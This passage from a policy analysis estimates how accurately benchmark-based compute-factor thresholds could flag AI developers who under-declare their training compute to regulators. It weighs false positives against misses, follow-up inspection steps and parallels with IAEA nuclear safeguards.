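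The spread is wider in the full sample of 809 models, at roughly 1.2. A 10× threshold would flag about 20% of them (some 160) if the inspector compared them with their own average. But small developers are about 12 times less efficient than the average major developer. If their models vary as widely as the full sample and the inspector uses the major developers' baseline, only about 4% of models from honest small developers would exceed 10× (own calculations). These developers would also have far more room to hide training.

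### When one model appears many times

Public data contain many fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and these versions inherit much of the base model's strength or weakness. Zhang and colleagues counted 197 versions of Llama 3 8B and 185 of Qwen2.5 14B among the leaderboard models in their data from the first three months of 2025 alone.

Such repetition makes the spread less certain than it would be with the same number of independent models. If all 122 major-developer models were independent, the 95% range for the spread would be about 0.56 to 0.72, and a 10× threshold would flag between 4% and 8% of honest models. If they came from only 34 base models, the same ratio of models to base models as in the full sample, the range would be 0.51 to 0.83, and the threshold would flag between 2% and 11% (own calculations, assuming a bell curve). The true uncertainty is probably between these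 two cases, since major developers tend to publish fewer versions of their models than hobbyists do.

Flags would also come in clusters. The seven models expected above 10× might come from only two or three base models, so one explanation could resolve several flags.

Testing many versions also raises the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold. For four versions of an honest model, the chance would be 21% if their deviations were independent, and closer to 5.6% if they mostly shared the base model's deviation (own calculation). Similarly, Zhang and colleagues don't build their curves from the best score at each level of compute, because that score tends to rise as people submit more models, even if nobody gets better at training them. An inspector should therefore decide which version to test before seeing the scores.

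### If some past declarations were false

All these calculations assume that developers honestly reported the compute used to train the 122 models. If some developers understated it, their models raised the baseline and widened the spread, so a threshold based on the data would be too lenient.

Contaminated reference data cause the same problem in other fields. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) tested methods that use past examples to define what is normal and detect exceptions. As the share of exceptions hidden among the past examples rose from 1% to 5%, the standard method's false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and the share of real exceptions it caught fell from 37% to 29%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that a hardware check can miss the prohibited activity for this reason without raising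 any alarm.

If a few of the past models had under-declared their compute, the results for compute factors would change only slightly. If 5% had under-declared by 10×, the true spread among honest models would be about 0.59. A 10× threshold would then flag 3.8% of honest models instead of 5.6%, and catch 47% of new 10× under-declarations instead of 50%. If 20% of past models had under-declared by 10×, the threshold would catch 34% of new 10× under-declarations (own calculations).

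It seems unlikely that many developers in this sample hid training compute. The sample ends in March 2025, well before developers risked EU penalties for misreporting, and many of the compute figures come from parameter and token counts that developers published for other reasons. Hidden compute could become a more serious problem as regulators add newer models whose developers could gain from reporting a low figure.

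### Error rates that researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured how often a test for undeclared training flags honest developers. The closest check on real models is by Zhang and colleagues, who studied what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute.

For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below. To fit it, they penalized a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, repeating this three times with data up to March 2025.

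The curve was meant to have 98% of models below it and to flag the other 2%. On MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, it flagged between 0% and 4% of later models. It flagged more of them on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The largest errors were mostly in a few groups of models with medium to high compute, which is a problem for a regulator interested mainly in large models.

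At 10^24 FLOP, the curve puts the 98th percentile on MMLU-Pro at a raw score of 56%, while the regression by Mertens and colleagues predicts about 41% for an average major developer in the latest period. That gap is equivalent to about 7× in compute, so fewer than 2% of these models would exceed a 10× threshold. A bell curve with a spread of 0.77 would instead put the 98th percentile at 38× (own calculations), and 10% of models would exceed the threshold.

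That comparison may make the test look better than it is. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied are fine-tuned versions of a few open base models, and many were made by amateurs, so the top 2% of that group may be no better than a fairly good model from a large company. Still, the comparison suggests that the bell curve could overstate the number of false positives at some sizes. The study doesn't show how many dishonest developers the curve would catch, because it included no models with known undeclared training.

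The other published figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who tested a detector of accelerations on simulated histories. When progress was steady, the detector gave false alarms in 38% of histories on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. They recommend using the detector to find cases for further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

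The detector follows the strongest models over time, fits a line with one bend, and raises an alarm if the slope after the bend is sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. Unlike the test for undeclared training, it doesn't use compute data or assess individual models. It also chooses the date of the bend that best fits the data, which makes random variation more likely to look like an acceleration. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how many honest developers a compute-factor threshold would flag.

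The simulation shows that a detector with a plausible design can have a high error rate that only testing reveals. On real data, the same detector narrowly missed a speed-up, because progress after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the 2× cutoff that Ho and colleagues used. A regulator could run a similar simulation for compute factors by adding hidden training to some artificial models and counting how many the test finds.

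Hardware measurements can be much more accurate than any of these thresholds. Kimpson's check, which monitors the electric current a chip draws, wrongly flagged only 0.1% to 0.6% of five-second recordings of permitted work. But Kimpson tested it on a single chip, and inspectors can use it only at a facility whose location they already know.

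## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

A 10× threshold would flag 5.6% of honestly declared models and half of those whose developers had hidden nine tenths of the training. The probability that a flagged model had undeclared training depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined models that had undeclared training.

### How often a flag would be right

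Suppose one model in 100 used ten times its declared compute and developers declared compute accurately for the other 99. The table shows what to expect on average (own calculations, with a spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude).

| Threshold | False positives | Chance of flagging the under-declared model | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 22 | 80% | 3% |
| 10× | 5.5 | 50% | 8% |
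| 30× | 0.9 | 22% | 19% |
| 100× | 0.07 | 6% | 43% |

With a 10× threshold, about eleven of every twelve flagged developers would be innocent. Even at 100×, where the test misses nearly every violation of this size, most flagged developers would still be innocent.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of under-declared models. At a 10× threshold, only 1% of flags would be correct if one model in 1,000 were under-declared, compared with half if one in ten were. Nobody has measured the base rate, so any figure we use for it is an assumption.

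To judge a single model, an inspector can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the model's compute factor would be if the developer had hidden training than if it had not. Multiplying the odds of a violation before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If compute factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,

likelihood ratio = exp[(μx − μ²/2) ÷ σ²]

where x is the logarithm (base 10) of the compute factor, μ is the hidden multiple in orders of magnitude and σ is the spread. For a model at exactly 10× and a suspected hidden multiple of 10×, the ratio is 3.5, which raises a 1% suspicion to 3.4%. The 8% in the table is higher because it covers every model above the threshold, including some far above it.

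DeepSeek-V3 had a compute factor of about 36× relative to an average major developer. Using the wider spread of 0.77, which includes differences between developers, an inspector who initially saw a 1% chance of a 10× under-declaration should have raised that to just under 6% (own calculation). That might justify sending DeepSeek a letter, but it would hardly justify accusing the company publicly.

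If extreme honest models are more common than a bell curve implies, a score is even weaker evidence of undeclared training. With the heavier-tailed distribution used earlier, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 9 for a model near 30× and then falls. A model at 100× is therefore more likely to be an honest outlier than one at 30×, and no score could raise a 1% suspicion of undeclared training above about 9% (own calculation).

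### Weighing the two errors

An inspector who knew the costs of both errors could calculate the best threshold. Call the cost of a false positive F, the cost of a miss M, and the probability of a violation, given the score, q. Flagging the model costs (1 − q) × F on average, and not flagging it costs q × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when q ÷ (1 − q) is greater than F ÷ M. In terms of the base rate p, the inspector should flag the model when

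likelihood ratio > K, where K = (F ÷ M) × (1 − p) ÷ p

With a bell curve, this gives a threshold of

log₁₀(threshold) = μ/2 + (σ²/μ) × ln K

The next table applies the formula to a base rate of 1%, a hidden multiple of 10× and a spread of 0.63. The last column compares the total cost of both kinds of error with the cost of having no test (own calculations).

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Best threshold | Honest models flagged | Violations caught | Saving from the test |
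|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48× | 0.4% | 14% | 6% |
| 20 | 14× | 3.6% | 42% | 24% |
| 99 | 3× | 21% | 79% | 57% |

When a miss is only five times as bad as a false positive, an inspector who uses the test with the best threshold does barely better than one who ignores the scores. The test becomes useful when that ratio is much higher.

The base rate affects the best threshold as much as the costs do. If a miss is as bad as 20 false positives, the best threshold is 113× when one model in 1,000 is under-declared, 14× when one in 100 is, and 3× when one in 20 is (own calculations). An inspector with other evidence against a developer, such as a report from an employee, should therefore use a much lower threshold for that developer than for others.

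With the same costs and a 1% base rate, reducing the spread from 0.63 to 0.27 lowers the best threshold from 14× to about 4×. The 0.27 figure is an optimistic estimate of the spread if every model were given the same fine-tuning. The test would then catch 92% of 10× under-declarations and flag 1% of honest models (own calculations).

To use the formula, the inspector must assume a size for the violation. If the spread is 0.63 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is 37× for a hidden multiple of 3× and 21× for a hidden multiple of 100×. The threshold for 3× is high because a small violation changes the score so little that only an extreme score is worth acting on. With the same weighting of errors, the best threshold is never below about 13×, whatever the hidden multiple (own calculations).

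A published threshold also gives developers a reason to adapt.

### What the errors cost

Nobody has put credible numbers on F and M, and they would differ between a European regulator and the parties to a treaty.

A false positive takes up staff time on both sides. An inquiry can also expose the trade secrets a competitor would most like to know, such as the number of parameters, the design of the model and the amount of training data. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the checking. If inspectors often investigate developers for being efficient, other developers may become reluctant to publish their methods or to cooperate.

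A wrong accusation can do more damage between states. China promised countermeasures over the American distillation accusations of 2026, which relied on more direct evidence than a benchmark score. If a government wrongly accused another of breaking a treaty because the other's model was surprisingly good, people would be less likely to believe its next accusation.

A miss means that a model above the limit goes without the evaluations, security measures and incident reports that the rules require. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that once someone has trained a model in violation of a rule, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Under a treaty, a miss can also leave the states that obeyed at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to restrain themselves at all if they can't trust others to do the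 same.

Missing a case of undeclared training may do less harm than it seems, because inspectors have already tested the model and know that it is very capable. In the EU, the Commission can regulate the model on that ground alone. A miss mainly conceals the developer's dishonesty and, under a treaty, perhaps a secret facility that could train the next model.

Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than 2× may have limited consequences, because a model's prediction error falls at best with the logarithm of compute. That would make it less serious that the test can barely detect violations of that size. The argument is weaker for a rule with a fixed limit, since a developer who secretly exceeds 10^25 FLOP by half avoids the same duties as one who exceeds it tenfold.

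### How many models an inspector would have to check

The number of false positives also depends on how many models developers release. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's AI compute. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes, following the 2017 to 2023 pattern. The table shows the yearly increases in their median totals (own calculation).

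| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 |

The uncertainty is large. By the end of 2028, the 90% range for the total above 10^25 FLOP is 103 to 306 models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, similar to Kumar and Manning's 24. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios give about 10 and 80. Its median for the start of 2030 is over 200. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might have to count them separately.

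The models that matter to the EU are mostly those declared just below 10^25 FLOP, since developers who declare more have already accepted the duties. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Their method spreads models roughly evenly across orders of magnitude, which implies about 15 a year between 10^24 and 10^25 too. But Epoch AI warns that the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the largest could be at least four times the number in the database, which would mean 60 or more a year.

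The next table shows the expected number of false positives a year. The last column is for a treaty whose inspectors check every new model above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 (own calculations, assuming all declarations are accurate).

| Threshold | EU, 15 models | EU, 60 models | Treaty, 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.4 | 13 | 9 |
| 10× | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 30× | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These numbers would rise if inspectors tested every fine-tuned version or if the baseline were out of date. Still, even a 3× threshold would produce at most about one case a month. A small office could handle that if each case began with a request for documents, so the workload is no reason to set the threshold high, though the harm each inquiry does could be a reason.

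With numbers this low, an inspector would need decades to learn the base rate from experience. If 1% of 40 models a year were under-declared by 10×, there would be one violation every two and a half years. A 10× threshold would catch about one violation every five years and flag about 11 honest models in those five years (own calculation).

### What should follow a flag

Both F and M depend on what the inspector does after a flag. If a flag leads to a confidential letter, a false positive does little harm, and the formula gives a low threshold. If it leads to a public accusation or a search of a data centre, F is much larger. M also has to be reduced when inquiries often fail. If they uncover only half of the real violations, a flag prevents only half of M on average, and the threshold rises from 14× to about 26× (own calculation).

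A single threshold for all responses therefore makes little sense. Inspectors should use a low threshold for a first step that takes few resources, and require stronger evidence before each more intrusive step.

The easiest step is to ask for documents that should already exist. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, even one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, to document the model's training compute, training time and energy use. The Commission can request this information. An inspector could also ask whether the developer distilled the model from a stronger one, which is probably the most common innocent explanation for a very high compute factor.

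The inspector can then check whether the developer's hardware count and design count differ by more than 10×, the limit Erben and colleagues propose. For smaller discrepancies, they suggest asking for the numbers behind each calculation. They also suggest making a third estimate from the energy used during training.

A limit of 10× seems too lenient for two counts that usually agree to within 2×. If the gaps between them follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of honest developers would have a gap above 3× (own calculation from the average gap of 1.4×). A developer who altered only one of the two figures could hide much less training under a 3× limit than under a 10× limit.

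A careful cheat would alter both. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect this fraud, and that a direct check would require access to the hardware. Consistent records should therefore lower an inspector's suspicion but not eliminate it.

According to Erben and colleagues, data on hardware use are typically less sensitive than details of the model's design and training data. To limit the secrets disclosed, an inspector could first ask for the number of chips and their running times, and ask about parameters and tokens only if those failed to explain the score.

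Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep billing records. An inspector can use these records to calculate the most compute a developer could have used on those chips. Suppose a developer declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP and rented 4,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Even at 60% of their top speed, the high end of the usual range, the chips could have performed at most about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.3 times the declared amount (own calculation). This rules out a 10× under-declaration unless the developer also used chips elsewhere.

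Erben and colleagues say this may not work because developers can split training between providers, and some developers and providers belong to the same company. They also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for the data and submit them as proof of compliance. An honest developer under suspicion would have a good reason to do so.

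If the records still don't explain the score, inspectors can interview staff or visit the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can test many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, without new technology, but only where states grant access. Erben and colleagues would reserve the most intrusive measures, such as monitoring suspected clusters from outside, for high-risk developers whom regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

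An inspector who arrives after training has finished may find little. Shavit's proposal would solve this by having chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, which inspectors could check against a record of the run kept by the developer. The chips must already be saving snapshots when training starts. For a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run well above 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimates that covering a future world stock of 10 million faster chips would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 who inspected nuclear facilities in 2021.

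The same is true of checks on electricity use. Kimpson detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training in a one-day recording of a chip's current, using a method that doesn't need to learn from examples of hidden training. An inspector with a strong but unproven suspicion could install a device that monitors current for the developer's next training run, though it can't show how the developer trained last year's model.

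Combining a low threshold with a records check can work better than raising the threshold. Suppose inspectors request records from every developer above 3× and compare the figures, and that this check wrongly implicates 1% of honest developers and catches half of the dishonest ones. With a 1% base rate and a hidden multiple of 10×, 64% of the developers still under suspicion would have hidden training, and the two steps together would catch 40% of violations. With a 30× threshold alone, 19% of the developers under suspicion would have hidden training, and inspectors would catch 22% of violations (own calculations, assuming that the two checks make independent errors). The catch rate for the records check is a guess, and it would be far lower if most cheats altered both figures.

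Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make a developer's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors can already treat refusal as a sign of a more serious violation. Treating refusal this way is fair only if honest developers can comply without giving away valuable secrets, which is another reason to ask for little at first. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government can't use the system against a rival.

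### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide when a discrepancy is large enough to investigate. The IAEA, the international agency that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, compares the amount of material that a plant's records say should be there with the amount that is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

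In plants that handle powders and liquids, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency combines these errors into a standard deviation and tests whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

Before the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing, it chooses the false-alarm probability, which is the chance of concluding that material is missing when nobody has taken any. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives 1% as an example and explains that a small value limits the number of false anomalies to investigate. In 2001, the IAEA usually set this probability at 5% or less.

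The agency also chooses a detection probability when it decides how many items to measure. The usual levels are 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). The real chance of detection can be lower, because an inspector may measure a container with material missing and fail to notice. The agency sets its goals in terms of a "significant quantity" (8 kg for plutonium), which is roughly enough material to make a bomb.

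A test for undeclared training does poorly by these standards. With a spread of 0.63, limiting false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 29×, which catches 23% of 10× under-declarations, close to the IAEA's low level. Allowing 5% false alarms raises this to 48%, about the medium level. With 1% false alarms, the test reaches the high level only when the developer under-declares by almost 190× or more. Reaching it for 10× under-declarations would require a spread of about 0.28 (own calculations).

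Fixing the false-alarm probability has a practical advantage over the cost formula because nobody has to agree on the base rate. But it still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one model in 100 is under-declared by 10×, a 1% false-alarm probability is the best choice only if a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in 1,000 is under-declared by that much, a miss has to be about 88 times as bad (own calculations).

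*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) already applies this approach to AI. It sets the false-alarm probability at 1%, simulates the power use of data centres with no large training runs, and places the threshold so that 1% of the simulations exceed it. The paper notes that a real inspector would have to obtain the threshold from its own data. An inspector using benchmark scores would likewise need a set of models whose declarations someone had checked.

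The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. Nuclear material doesn't appear or vanish, so unless someone has diverted some, any difference between the recorded and measured amounts is error. The IAEA can estimate that error by measuring samples of known composition and by studying years of past inspections. But the differences in capability between AI models trained with equal compute are mostly real, and no reference model shows how efficient a developer ought to be.

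The errors are also much larger for AI models than for nuclear material. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. An AI model whose compute was declared honestly, but which is one standard deviation above the baseline, scores as if it had been trained with more than four times that compute.

Even 1% can be too much, because at a plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium between two inventories it would amount to 8 kg, or one significant quantity. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, someone would have to take about 29 kg before the agency had a 90% chance of noticing from the accounts alone (own calculation). The agency also uses seals, cameras and unannounced visits, and it can carry out special inspections when a state's explanations are inadequate.

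The biggest difference between nuclear safeguards and AI monitoring may be the inspectors' powers. States have agreed in advance to let IAEA inspectors measure material on site, so an alarm leads to a known procedure. An inspector who flags an AI model has no comparable right to enter a data centre abroad. Until states grant that right, the inspector may have to leave a suspicious score unresolved, and lowering the threshold would only produce more unresolved cases.
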